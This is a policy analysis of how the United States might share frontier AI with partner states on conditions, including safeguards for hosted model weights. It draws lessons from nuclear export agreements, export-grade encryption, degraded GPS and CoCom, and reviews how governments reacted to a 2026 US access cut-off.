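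| What the tester can do | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Getting past safeguards | Access that outlasts the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions and see answers | Medium | Not applicable | High | Medium |
| Read the model's internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | Not applicable |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | High | High | High |
| Use the servers that run it | Medium | Medium | Low | High |

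Even a tester who can only ask questions poses a medium risk of theft, because they can use the answers to train another model, a technique called distillation. Deeper access allows better tests but creates other dangers. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

To reduce these risks, Hurel and colleagues recommend giving testers only the access their task requires, recording their sessions and having their passwords expire automatically. Contracts should require testers to report breaches and to destroy the data when testing ends. The developer can check the expiry dates and recordings itself, but it has to trust the tester to destroy the data, and it will hear about a breach only if the tester notices and reports it.

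The matrix is a useful checklist, but the paper describes the ratings as indicative. It also limits the matrix to private companies and independent researchers, so the matrix doesn't directly cover a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute. A government tester may not want the developer to record its secret test questions. The tester could instead keep the full log and give the developer only what it needs to investigate an incident.

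### An example: hosting a frontier model in the Netherlands

Suppose the Dutch government wants to run an American developer's best model in its own data centre. It can buy the chips without a US licence. Because BIS repealed its export control on closed model weights, most of the conditions would come from a contract with the developer. The US government would probably still want a say, and could impose a licence requirement by letter.

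| Condition | Who verifies it | What happens after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| No owner or contractor from an embargoed country | Dutch security service, which shares its findings with Washington | The Dutch replace the company and review its work |
| Chips stay in the building | Chipmaker, through location checks, and inspectors | Inspectors visit, and the supplier halts further shipments |
| Building and network meet an agreed security level | An auditor that both governments accept | The developer holds back new versions until the Dutch fix the problem |
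| Staff pass security vetting | Dutch security service | The person loses access, and investigators check what they did |
| Weights stay encrypted except inside approved chips | Developer's software, whenever the model starts | The developer withholds the key |
| Outgoing data stays below a limit | Auditor, with automatic alarms | The operator cuts the connection and looks for copied files |
| Users from other countries need permission | Auditor, from the operator's logs | The operator closes the accounts |
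| The operator reports incidents within 24 hours | Auditor, by comparing reports with the logs | The developer can suspend or end the agreement |

The encryption condition lets the Dutch run the model without being able to read its weights. The developer delivers the weights encrypted. When the model starts, each chip proves that it is genuine and is running approved software, a process called attestation. The developer's server releases the key only after this check, and the weights are readable only inside a protected part of the hardware. A company other than the chipmaker can do the checking. Intel, for example, offers attestation for Nvidia's H100 and B200.

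This protects well against a dishonest administrator, but less well against a state that owns the building and can take the machines apart. Hurel and colleagues also warn of side-channel attacks, in which an attacker works out secrets from indirect clues such as power use or timing.

The limit on outgoing data is cruder but makes theft much slower. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about one terabyte if each parameter needs one byte. A thief could copy it in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. With a limit of 10 megabits per second, copying it would take more than nine days, which gives the alarms a reasonable chance of detecting the theft before it is complete. The limit still allows about 300,000 tokens of text a second, enough to answer roughly 6,000 people at once. It does not stop someone from walking out with a disk, so the guards have to check for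 disks.

The contract should specify in advance how the response to a minor breach, such as a late report, differs from the response to a stolen model. For small failures, the developer can set a deadline for fixing the problem and delay upgrades. If the operator has let a forbidden customer use the model, the developer can withhold the next key the service needs to keep running, which shuts it down. If someone has stolen readable weights, neither step will recover them. The two governments can only look for the thief, warn the people most at risk and fix whatever flaw the thief used before it exposes the next version.

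### Sovereignty and the off-switch

A partner may find these terms humiliating as well as inconvenient. American inspectors in a Dutch government data centre could learn which agencies use it and how the building is protected. The developer could also use its key to cut off access, and after the June order on Fable 5, the Dutch would have good reason to ask who else could use the key that way.

The supplier replies that the Dutch are asking for something nobody can take back, and that the conditions also protect them from spies and dishonest contractors. These reasons strongly support inspections, but they do little to show that the inspectors must be American. An auditor both sides trust can compare serial numbers and test alarms without reading anyone's files, and can report to Washington only whether the site passed.

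The off-switch is harder to justify as protection against theft, since a thief with a readable copy doesn't need the key. It is more useful against misuse by the host, or by a future government that turns hostile. The two sides could make a cutoff less abrupt by having each key last, for example, 30 days. If Washington then ordered the developer to stop issuing keys, Dutch hospitals would have up to a month to switch to another model. However, a host that broke the rules could also keep using the model for up to a month.

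Chip suppliers have so far avoided this problem by promising that there is no switch. Nvidia repeated this promise about its monitoring software in a CNBC story carried by Vietnam Star. Not everyone believes it, and Tom's Hardware reports that China's cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia for questioning over verification functions. With a location check alone, the supplier learns only where a chip is, so most partners could accept one at little risk.

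Foster wants to go further next year with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and would require that licence to be verified before the chip could connect. That would make smuggled chips much less useful, which no location check can do. But it would also give the US government power over every data centre that uses advanced chips, including those of its closest allies.

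## Evidence from nuclear technology, encryption and satellite navigation

Governments attached conditions to dual-use technology long before AI, and nuclear power has the longest record. Exporters have spent seventy years trying to share nuclear power without spreading nuclear weapons. A reactor produces plutonium, which can be used in weapons, as well as electricity. A plant that enriches uranium to a few percent for reactor fuel can also enrich it to about 90 percent for a bomb.

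### From Atoms for Peace to the Emirati promise

After the Second World War, the United States shared almost none of its nuclear knowledge, even with Britain, which had helped build the first bomb. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 anyway, and Britain followed in 1952. In December 1953 President Eisenhower changed course and offered civilian nuclear technology to other countries in his Atoms for Peace speech to the United Nations. The United States and other suppliers then trained foreign scientists and provided research reactors, which are small reactors for experiments and making medical isotopes. The United States supplied one to Iran in the 1960s, along with weapons-grade uranium to run it, as Fuhrmann recounts in his 2008 dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*.

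The early conditions on nuclear exports were weak. Canada supplied India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. Both did so on the understanding that India would use them peacefully, but no international inspectors checked. In 1974 India tested a device containing plutonium from that reactor and described the test as a peaceful explosion.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, turned such understandings into a general bargain. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty does not forbid enrichment, so a member can legally build much of what it would need for a bomb. A member can also leave on three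 months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

The United States adds terms of its own. Before American companies can export reactors or fuel, the government must conclude a "123 agreement", named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act, with the buyer's government. Partners need American consent to enrich or reprocess the material or pass it to a third country, and the United States can demand the return of everything it supplied if a partner tests a bomb. Since 1978 partners have also had to accept inspections at all their nuclear sites, including those with no American equipment.

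In 2009 the United Arab Emirates went further and promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, a commitment known as the "Gold Standard". Taiwan later became the second partner to make it, according to Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*. But the State Department did not want to require it of everyone. Rose Gottemoeller, then its senior arms control official, said she disliked the term because it implied that other agreements were inadequate. Saudi Arabia has long resisted the same promise, and the Emirati agreement lets the UAE ask for new terms if a neighbour gets a better deal.

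Suppliers that set strict terms can also lose customers. The Center on Global Energy Policy (2020) thought the best course for non-proliferation alone would be for the United States to invest in its nuclear industry until it could compete worldwide. It considered this unlikely and recommended changing how Washington negotiates its agreements. The UAE itself bought its power station from South Korea.

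In an AI version of the Emirati promise, a partner would accept hosted models and agree not to train frontier models of its own. This would be much harder to get. The UAE gave up little of commercial value, because a country with a few reactors saves money by importing fuel, but many governments see training their own models as the main purpose of their AI policy.

### What the statistical studies measured

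Political scientists disagree about whether peaceful nuclear assistance has led to weapons. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, used more than 2,000 bilateral civilian cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He counted agreements of all kinds, including those for training scientists, and concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, looked only at sensitive assistance, meaning help designing a weapon, a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or help building an enrichment or reprocessing plant. He found twelve recipients between 1945 and 2000.

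Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, instead looked at whether a country had a power reactor running or under construction. He also cites Brown and Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), which found that countries receiving IAEA technical aid on the fuel cycle were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. The IAEA was founded both to promote nuclear technology and to inspect it, so this result suggests that the two jobs may conflict.

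| Study | What the country had | Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | One more civilian agreement | Starting a weapons programme | Risk 11 to 12 percent higher |
| Fuhrmann | One more civilian agreement | Acquiring a weapon | Risk 8 to 12 percent higher |
| Kroenig | Sensitive assistance | Acquiring a weapon | Risk 711 percent higher, or 338 percent among states already seeking one |
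| Miller | A power reactor, running or under construction | Starting a weapons programme | Odds 40 percent higher, not statistically significant |

Fuhrmann and Kroenig both used a Cox proportional hazard model, which estimates the risk that a country takes a step in a given year if it has not done so already:

risk = baseline risk × e^(βx + other factors)

Fuhrmann's dissertation estimates a coefficient of 0.106 for each nuclear cooperation agreement a country has received, so each agreement multiplies the risk that the country starts a weapons programme by e^0.106, or about 1.11. Argentina had 15 agreements in 1968 and 23 in 1978, when it began its programme. Fuhrmann puts the resulting increase in risk at 88 percent, which is eight times 11, but the effects compound, so his model implies about 133 percent (e^0.848 = 2.33). The estimate is also imprecise. His standard error gives a 95 percent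 range from almost no increase to about 24 percent per agreement. Having a military rival raised the risk far more, by 868 percent.

Kroenig's estimated effect is much larger, but it is based on few cases. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period he studied, and three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received sensitive assistance. The result held when he removed each of the three in turn. When he compared recipients with countries that had received no such assistance but were similar in wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and other measures, the estimated effect grew to more than 1,200 percent.

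In Miller's raw figures for 1954 to 2000, countries with a reactor running or under construction had a 0.51 percent chance of starting a weapons programme in any year, compared with 0.20 percent for other countries. That is about four new programmes in the first group and eleven in the second. The difference seems to support the older worry, but it shrank to the 40 percent in the table once he allowed for wealth and industrial capacity. Industrial capacity alone multiplied the odds of starting a programme by seven.

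Miller acknowledges that his statistical test has limited power, and with so few cases it cannot rule out a moderate effect. His historical evidence is more persuasive. Twenty-eight countries had nuclear energy programmes and never pursued a weapon. Only five of the countries that did pursue one had started an energy programme first, and only one of those, Argentina, already had a power reactor running.

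### What could reconcile the results

Differences in what each country received explain much of the disagreement. France built Israel a large reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, gave it a weapon design and let Israeli observers attend French nuclear tests. Israel had assembled its first weapon by 1967, without ever having a nuclear power station. Its case therefore supports Kroenig's finding about sensitive assistance, and it appears in Miller's data as a country that got the bomb without an energy programme.

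Fuhrmann's broader measure falls between these two. It includes research reactors, which Miller leaves out. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. A government that signs many agreements gets trained people and experience even if it builds no power stations. That could plausibly make a weapons programme easier to start, though by much less than a reprocessing plant would.

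Another part of the difference may come from how suppliers chose which countries received technology. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, tested why suppliers signed agreements and found that concern about proliferation explained very little. His dissertation shows that suppliers favoured their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and that countries seeking nuclear weapons were more likely to receive civilian technology. A country with a dangerous neighbour may want both nuclear weapons and a powerful ally, so agreements and weapons programmes could appear together even if the agreements did not cause the programmes.

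Statistical controls for rivalry and conflict remove some of this problem, but nobody has a good measure of how badly a government secretly wanted the bomb. Kroenig comes closest by comparing only countries that were already seeking one. Among these countries, sensitive assistance still increases the risk greatly, but by a factor of about four instead of eight, as one would expect if some of the larger effect came from suppliers choosing determined recipients.

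Civilian nuclear help can also restrain a recipient. According to Miller, a nuclear energy programme attracts spies and inspectors, and gives suppliers something they can withdraw. He examined 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries that were pursuing nuclear weapons. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 15 percent of assessments when the country also had an energy programme, and in 52 percent when it did not. But their assessments were not much more accurate overall when there was an energy programme, because they overestimated the weapons programme in 48 percent of those cases, compared with 15 percent of the others.

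Countries pursuing weapons alongside an energy programme faced American sanctions in 29 percent of years, compared with 9 percent for those without an energy programme. When Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands over their nuclear programme, most said Taiwan had to accept them because nuclear plants would soon supply half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Sweden had planned to make plutonium for weapons as a by-product of nuclear power, but then found that reactors running on American enriched uranium were cheaper, and these came with American inspections. Washington kept the fuel cheap to encourage such choices.

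Taiwan also feared losing American military protection, so fuel was only one of the pressures on it. The restraint did not always work, as France, India, Pakistan and South Africa all acquired nuclear weapons while they had nuclear energy programmes. The United States did not threaten France with sanctions, and it waived those on India and Pakistan when other interests took priority.

The evidence best supports distinguishing between sharing the use of a technology and sharing the means of producing it. Sensitive nuclear assistance was dangerous, but supplying power reactors that depended on imported fuel and were open to inspection did not clearly lead to weapons. General nuclear training probably carried a small risk that is hard to measure.

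### Uranium, chips and model weights

Hosted access to an AI model resembles a reactor with imported fuel, because the partner gets the benefit and the supplier keeps the means of production. The supplier has even tighter control with AI, since a reactor can run for a year or more on the fuel it already has, while a provider can close an account in minutes. The nuclear record therefore gives some support to offering partners cheap, reliable hosted access so that they have less reason to build their own systems. It also suggests that a supplier that cuts off access carelessly gives its partner a reason to pay for independence. The Belfer Center, in a policy brief on Miller's work, warns that American leverage over nuclear programmes is already weakening as the American share of the market falls.

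Model weights are more like sensitive assistance, and they spread more easily. Kroenig describes a chain in which the Soviet Union helped China from 1958, China helped Pakistan in the 1980s, and Pakistan then supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. The chain took four decades, partly because nuclear technology depends on practical skill. Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until its enrichment plant was working. But a competent engineering team with enough chips can run a copied model without visiting experts, so onward transfer is a greater danger with weights than it was with centrifuges.

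Advanced chips are the closest AI equivalent to enriched uranium. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, and inspectors can weigh it. Inspectors can also count advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. However, the amount of uranium needed for a bomb falls only slowly as designs improve, while the computing power needed for a given AI ability probably falls by a factor of three or more each year. Chip controls can therefore delay a rival or limit the scale of what it does, but they cannot keep a given capability out of reach for decades, as uranium controls sometimes have.

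Even uranium controls have limits. Miller cites research by Scott Kemp showing that a country with modest technical skills could build its own centrifuges, and that most countries that did so escaped detection at the time. Through export controls, suppliers learn a good deal about their customers but much less about governments that don't buy from them. Similarly, AI providers learn nothing about people who run open-weight models at home.

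### Export-grade encryption

In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon under its export rules, but allowed companies to sell deliberately weaker software, with short keys, abroad. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, had a 128-bit version for Americans and a 40-bit version for export. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. American intelligence agencies could search through a trillion keys, and the government presumably hoped that few others could.

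That hope did not last. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message protected by the export version in about eight days, using computers at several research institutions. Strong encryption was also spreading abroad without permission. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released his PGP encryption program in 1991, and copies soon appeared on computers overseas. His supporters later printed the source code as a book, which they could export legally, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to recover the code. In January 2000 the US government largely abandoned its restrictions and let companies export strong encryption to most customers.

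The weak keys outlived the policy. Many websites had added support for them so that foreign browsers could connect, and nobody removed it. In March 2015 researchers, including a team at the French institute Inria, announced an attack called FREAK, which worked in four steps:

1. The attacker sits between a user and a website, for example on a public wireless network, and changes the browser's opening message so that it asks for export-grade encryption.
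2. The website, which still supports it, replies with a 512-bit key of a kind that the old rules had allowed.
3. A flaw in the browser makes it accept this key, although it had asked for a stronger one.
4. The attacker breaks the key and reads or alters the traffic.

By 2015 anyone could break a 512-bit key in several hours with about $100 of rented computing power. Many servers kept using the same key for days or longer, so an attacker who broke it once could attack many visitors. About a third of websites with trusted security certificates were vulnerable when researchers announced the flaw. The affected sites included those of the White House and the National Security Agency. Two months later another team described Logjam, a similar attack on a different kind of export-grade key.

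Part of this lesson does not apply to hosted AI, because a provider can retire an old model without waiting for millions of websites to change their settings. But a weakened open-weight model would be as hard to retire as the old keys were.

The encryption precedent does apply to defensive uses of AI. Foreigners and Americans used the same internet, so weaker encryption for foreigners eventually weakened everyone's security. If allied companies get an AI model that is worse at finding software flaws, they will leave more flaws in code that Americans also run. A government can reasonably withhold a model's ability to write attacks, but it has much less to gain from withholding the ability to find and fix flaws.

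### The blurred GPS signal

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a cleaner case because the supplier kept control of the satellites. A receiver calculates its position from the time signals take to arrive from several satellites. From 1990 the US military deliberately disturbed the timing of the civilian signal, a practice it called selective availability. Radio waves travel 30 metres in 100 billionths of a second, so tiny timing errors made civilian positions wrong by up to about 100 metres. American and allied forces had receivers with secret keys that removed the error.

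Degrading the civilian GPS signal almost immediately caused problems for the United States itself. During the Gulf War, American forces had too few military receivers and many soldiers used civilian ones, so the Pentagon stopped degrading the signal until the war ended.

Civilians found a way to correct the error that the US military deliberately added to civilian GPS signals. A fixed station that knows its exact location can compare it with the position GPS reports and broadcast the difference. Nearby receivers have almost the same error, so they can subtract it. This technique, differential GPS, reduced errors to a few metres. The US Coast Guard built a network of these stations for ships, so the government was paying to correct an error its own military was adding.

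President Clinton ended selective availability, the deliberate degradation of civilian GPS signals, on 1 May 2000, and civilian receivers became up to ten times more accurate overnight. By then the military had shown that it could deny the signal in a particular region during a conflict, so it no longer needed to reduce accuracy for every civilian user in peacetime.

Hosted AI is closer to GPS than to exported software, but GPS satellites broadcast the same civilian signal to everyone, while an AI provider can set different limits for each account. A permanently degraded version for all foreigners is therefore harder to justify. Users found ways to correct the degraded GPS signal, and customers with a weaker AI model can often make up some of the difference with better software tools or by letting the model try many times, but no simple correction will turn a weak model into a strong one.

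After the United States stopped degrading the GPS signal, the European Union still built its own system, Galileo, and China built BeiDou. Both wanted a service that Washington could not switch off, which a better GPS signal did not give them.

### CoCom and the trouble with common rules

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep military and advanced civilian technology from the Soviet bloc. Its members eventually included nearly all of NATO, Japan and Australia. CoCom was not based on a treaty. Members agreed on common lists of controlled goods, and any member could veto another's request for an exception. Each government applied the rules through its own laws and officials.

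The allies traded more with the Soviet bloc than the United States did, and often thought the American lists of restricted exports were too long. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop a Soviet gas pipeline to western Europe by forbidding European companies to supply equipment made with American technology. Britain and France ordered their companies to honour the contracts anyway, and Reagan lifted the ban within five months.

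Enforcement varied as well. In the early 1980s Japan's Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union advanced machine tools for shaping ship propellers, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computer controls. Toshiba Machine had told Japanese officials that it was exporting simpler equipment. Americans blamed the sale for making Soviet submarines quieter and harder to find, though the submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived. Congress punished both companies with import bans several years after the delivery, when nobody could get the machines back.

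CoCom probably still slowed Soviet access to Western computers and machine tools. But its members agreed mainly because they faced a common enemy, and they dissolved it in March 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996 with a larger membership that included Russia, and no member can veto another's exports.

Allies trying to control AI chips today have one advantage over CoCom. CoCom had to control thousands of products from many manufacturers, while the most advanced AI chips depend on a small number of companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A few governments can therefore accomplish a lot if they agree. If they disagree, a conflict like the pipeline dispute could follow, because American rules on AI chips also claim authority over foreign companies that use American technology. The deception in the Toshiba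 case also remains possible, since a server can be falsely described on a form just as a machine tool was.

Common rules would be hardest to keep for model weights. CoCom could survive one illegal sale because the Soviet Union got only a few machines and needed spare parts and skilled operators to use them. If one member of an AI coalition lets a company publish the weights of a powerful model, every rival can download them the same day, however strictly the other members enforce their rules.

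## How partner states respond to conditional access

A partner that accepts American chips or hosted models on conditions has to guess whether the supplier will keep its side of the bargain. The current US government may sincerely promise continued access, but it can change its mind, and a later government need not honor the promise. This uncertainty, which economists call a credible commitment problem, makes access less valuable to the partner even while access continues uninterrupted.

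Suppose a hospital spends $10 million rebuilding its records system around an American AI model and expects to save $3 million a year for five years. With secure access, it ends up $5 million ahead. If there is a 20 percent chance each year after the first that access ends for good, the expected saving falls from $15 million to about $10.1 million, and the project barely breaks even. The hospital might reasonably turn down a good product because of this risk, even if the supplier would never have cut it off.

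### When a backup is worth paying for

A government can protect itself by paying for a backup, such as a national data centre that runs open-weight models. The backup pays for itself when:

p × s × L > K

Here p is the chance of a cut-off in a given year, L is the loss a cut-off would cause, s is the share of that loss the backup would avoid, and K is what the backup costs each year. Suppose L is $2 billion, s is one half and K is $100 million. With a 2 percent chance of a cut-off, the backup saves an average of $20 million a year and isn't worth buying. It breaks even at a 10 percent chance.

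How far a single cut-off should raise p depends on how sure the government was of its earlier estimate. An estimate of 2 percent could carry the weight of 50 years' experience with one cut-off. Another cut-off the next year would make two in 51 years, or about 4 percent. If the same estimate carried the weight of only five years' experience (0.1 cut-offs in five years), the new cut-off would make 1.1 in six years, or about 18 percent. The table shows the average yearly saving in each case.

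| Share of loss avoided (s) | p = 2% | p = 4% | p = 18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $8 million | $16 million | $72 million |
| 0.5 | $20 million | $40 million | $180 million |
| 0.8 | $32 million | $64 million | $288 million |

At $100 million, the backup is worth buying only if the government was already unsure and the backup is fairly good. The June order, which covered two models released three days earlier, probably did most governments little direct damage. It mattered more as evidence about p.

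The model leaves out several factors. A supplier can extract concessions just by threatening a cut-off, so a backup may be useful even if it never runs. Working on it may also train local engineers. But a backup that runs on American chips could fail in the same dispute as the service it replaces.

The model also treats each country separately. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) studies what happens when many countries protect themselves at once. In the paper's model, a dominant state's power comes from how much worse off its partners would be without its services. Each partner builds its own alternative to reduce that loss but ignores the cost to the others, so together they give up too many of the benefits of a shared system. The dominant state can therefore gain by limiting its own ability to coerce, because more partners then stay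 in the system.

Clayton and colleagues' main example is payment systems, which get more useful as more people join. This is less true of AI models. In the simplest version of their theory, every country breaks away completely, which no American partner has done over AI.

### What governments said and did after June

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, responded within two days. He blamed nobody for the cut-off, but said that "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this", according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). Canada already had a plan to diversify. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026) shows that the government had launched a national strategy, including a "sovereign AI foundation", on 4 June, eight days before the order.

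At the G7 summit in Evian, French President Emmanuel Macron welcomed American recognition that advanced models could be dangerous, but called the order "strictly nationalist". Newsday (2026) reports that he urged the United States not to keep the best AI to itself, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down. Bitter (2026) recounts in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that the G7 leaders agreed to share data and develop common standards for assessing models. They did not settle who would get access.

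A European Commission spokesman said the episode underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty, according to the Washington think tank CEPA. Austria urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*), but moving servers to Vienna would probably not have exempted the company from US export law. The EU also sent a delegation to Washington to plan regular talks on technology, although the Commission told Axios that EU laws were not up for negotiation.

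The EU had already announced its largest relevant spending plan, InvestAI, in February 2025. The plan aimed to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for very large data centres called gigafactories. On 30 July 2026 the Commission opened a tender for up to seven of them, offering up to €10 billion of public money and hoping for €20 billion or more from investors. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that the public commitment had shrunk over those 18 months. Even the combined €30 billion is about 5 percent of what five American companies may spend in 2026, mostly on AI.

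Britain's main programmes also predate the order. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity* that the government began a £500 million investment programme for domestic AI companies in April. A group of British firms planned to release an open-weight national model in late 2026, trained on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training a frontier model draws 25 to 35 times as much.

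Japan has stayed close to Washington while investing in areas where it is already strong. Its Noetra project, with 44 investors, is developing models for robots and factories. The project plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so Washington could still interrupt it.

The table separates the promises from the results. It also includes the two Gulf states, whose plans are among the largest.

| Programme | Promised or planned | Results by mid-2026 |
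|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | Up to €10 billion public, at least €20 billion private | Tender open, first sites expected around mid-2028 |
| British public computing | £2 billion, to expand capacity twentyfold by 2030 | Capacity up about tenfold in a year |
| British national supercomputer | £750 million | None yet, planned for 2030 |
| Japan's Noetra | A general model around fiscal 2028, a robotics model around 2030 | Investors and research partners in place |
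| Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN | Over $100 billion, 2,200 megawatts of data centres | Arabic-language models |
| United Arab Emirates | A 5-gigawatt campus | About $148 billion reportedly invested at home and abroad since early 2024, Falcon open-weight models |

Woodward and Rogoyski cite a CNAS index in which the UAE and Japan account for over two-thirds of disclosed spending on national AI programmes. About 70 percent of the projects in the index have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A state that builds a data centre to escape American cloud companies may therefore depend on American chips instead. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) adds that AI companies have learned to sell "sovereignty" as a service, which can hide this dependence from the governments that buy the service.

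### Pooling money and engineers

No partner can easily afford a frontier model alone, so some are combining their efforts. In April the Canadian developer Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha made a deal that Fortune (2026) presents as a sign of a counterweight to the United States and China. *Public AI is the new multilateralism* (Taylor and Tan, 2025) reports that several laboratories and cloud companies pooled their computing power for Apertus, an open model built in Switzerland.

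In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) sets out the most detailed plan for going further. He estimates that an allied frontier model would cost about $500 billion over four years. More than half would buy and house some 3 million advanced chips, $65 billion would pay staff, and $80 billion would fund benefits, such as cheaper electricity, to keep voters' support. He considers the EU, Canada and Australia the most likely members, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they need American security guarantees. The United States could also offer any member a better deal for leaving.

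The backup formula sets a high bar for the project, which would cost $125 billion a year. If the yearly chance of a cut-off is 18 percent and the model would avoid 80 percent of the damage, a cut-off would have to cost the members about $870 billion to justify the project. The real cost would be lower if the project succeeded, because the members would own a valuable company. Leicht himself doesn't expect governments to try.

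The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) is more hopeful. It considers a competitive model feasible if mid-sized powers pool computing power, talent and data, but it puts the EU's share of the world's AI computing power at 5 percent, compared with about 75 percent for the United States. These figures better support Woodward and Rogoyski's judgement that no state outside the two leaders is on a credible path to the frontier.

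Leicht thinks a cheaper model that trails the frontier would be a poor substitute. He argues that if Washington restricts access to the best AI, a second-best model won't help, and if it doesn't, partners can import the best. That overlooks intermediate cases, such as a cut-off that lasts a few months or covers only some models. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues that models near the frontier are good enough for most work in manufacturing, health care and shipping. In the formula, s is therefore high for a tax office and low for a team looking for unknown software flaws.

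Governments could also pool their purchasing. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. Brookings proposes that European, Japanese and South Korean buyers commit part of their budgets to each other's AI suppliers. It points to Airbus, which had firm orders and one company responsible for delivery. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had neither and never produced a competitor to the American providers.

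### Open weights and China's offer

The cheapest backup is a model someone else has already trained. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic facilities to run such a model for government and essential services would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and that adapting a model to a national language would cost less than $10 million. They advise governments to store the weights themselves, since a download site can close as easily as a hosted service. Governments also need enough hardware to run the model. For example, Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips for Kimi K3.

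China offers much of what such a government needs. Its companies publish strong models for free, and Huawei has been marketing DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America, according to RUSI. In July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, which gives governments an alternative to Pax Silica. The AI chips it sells are the weakest part of the offer. Chinese developers go to great lengths to smuggle or rent Nvidia chips, which suggests China has few good chips of its own to spare.

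A country can keep a Chinese model it has already downloaded, but Woodward and Rogoyski note that China could restrict future releases, for example if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

Washington could also make this backup harder to use. In July, after reports that the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, a group representing 179 founders and companies asked it to regulate dangerous uses instead of publication. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others issued a statement defending open weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying for the opposite position. A partner with its own copy could keep running the model, but its companies might hesitate to use it if they also did business in the United States.

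### Joining anyway, and bargaining

Many governments joined American arrangements while complaining about them. The EU signed up to Pax Silica in late June, after France initially opposed it. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government relations at Cohere, told Axios that governments would work with American companies where they could and "build around what we can't." Joining requires little of a government because the commitments aren't binding, and it may slightly reduce its chance of being cut off. But Chatham House had warned in February that a government that aligns with a superpower is betting on continued access rather than hedging against its loss.

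Partners can also bargain with things the United States needs. The Dutch company ASML leads the world in lithography machines, which print the circuits on advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield" in which the members of an allied AI project would withhold lithography machines, materials and perhaps memory if Washington stopped selling chips to the project. He hopes Nvidia, which would suffer first, would then lobby for the sales to continue.

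It would be dangerous for the Netherlands to make this threat alone. US export rules already cover some foreign equipment made with American technology, and CEPA reports that American lawmakers have introduced a bill to extend restrictions on Dutch and Japanese lithography machines. Taiwan would find it even harder to threaten the US because it relies on the US for arms. Brookings advises partners to treat mutual dependence as a reason for restraint and not to use these positions as pressure at all. It says Washington might respond to even a careful joint effort with tariffs or stricter chip licences.

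Offering money and energy has brought quicker results. The UAE, which could offer both investment and sites for huge data centres, got its chip deal in 2025. It has also financed a supercomputer in India that uses American chips, which gives the UAE some influence of its own. Few other partners have that much capital to spend.

Ordinary customers also give partner states leverage. Macron warned that American AI companies could lose value if access were switched on and off. These companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, but the June order showed that the US government may accept those losses.

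### Whether restrictions drive partners away

CEPA argued in a July commentary that European and Asian customers were turning to "less erratic sources" of AI, to China's benefit. The Stimson Center also expects some countries to choose Chinese systems because Washington might withhold its own. Speeches since June support this view, but spending supports it less, because most of the large programmes were under way before the order. A survey of government strategies on three continents by Crawford, Van Oosterom and colleagues (2026), published before the order, found governments determined not to let Washington and Beijing dictate the future of AI.

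The opposing claim is that partners have no good enough alternative. This is largely true of cyber defence, where the best open-weight models are still months behind. European governments kept asking for Mythos after the cut-off, and *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes allies demanding access while building their own military AI. The claim is much weaker for everyday office work.

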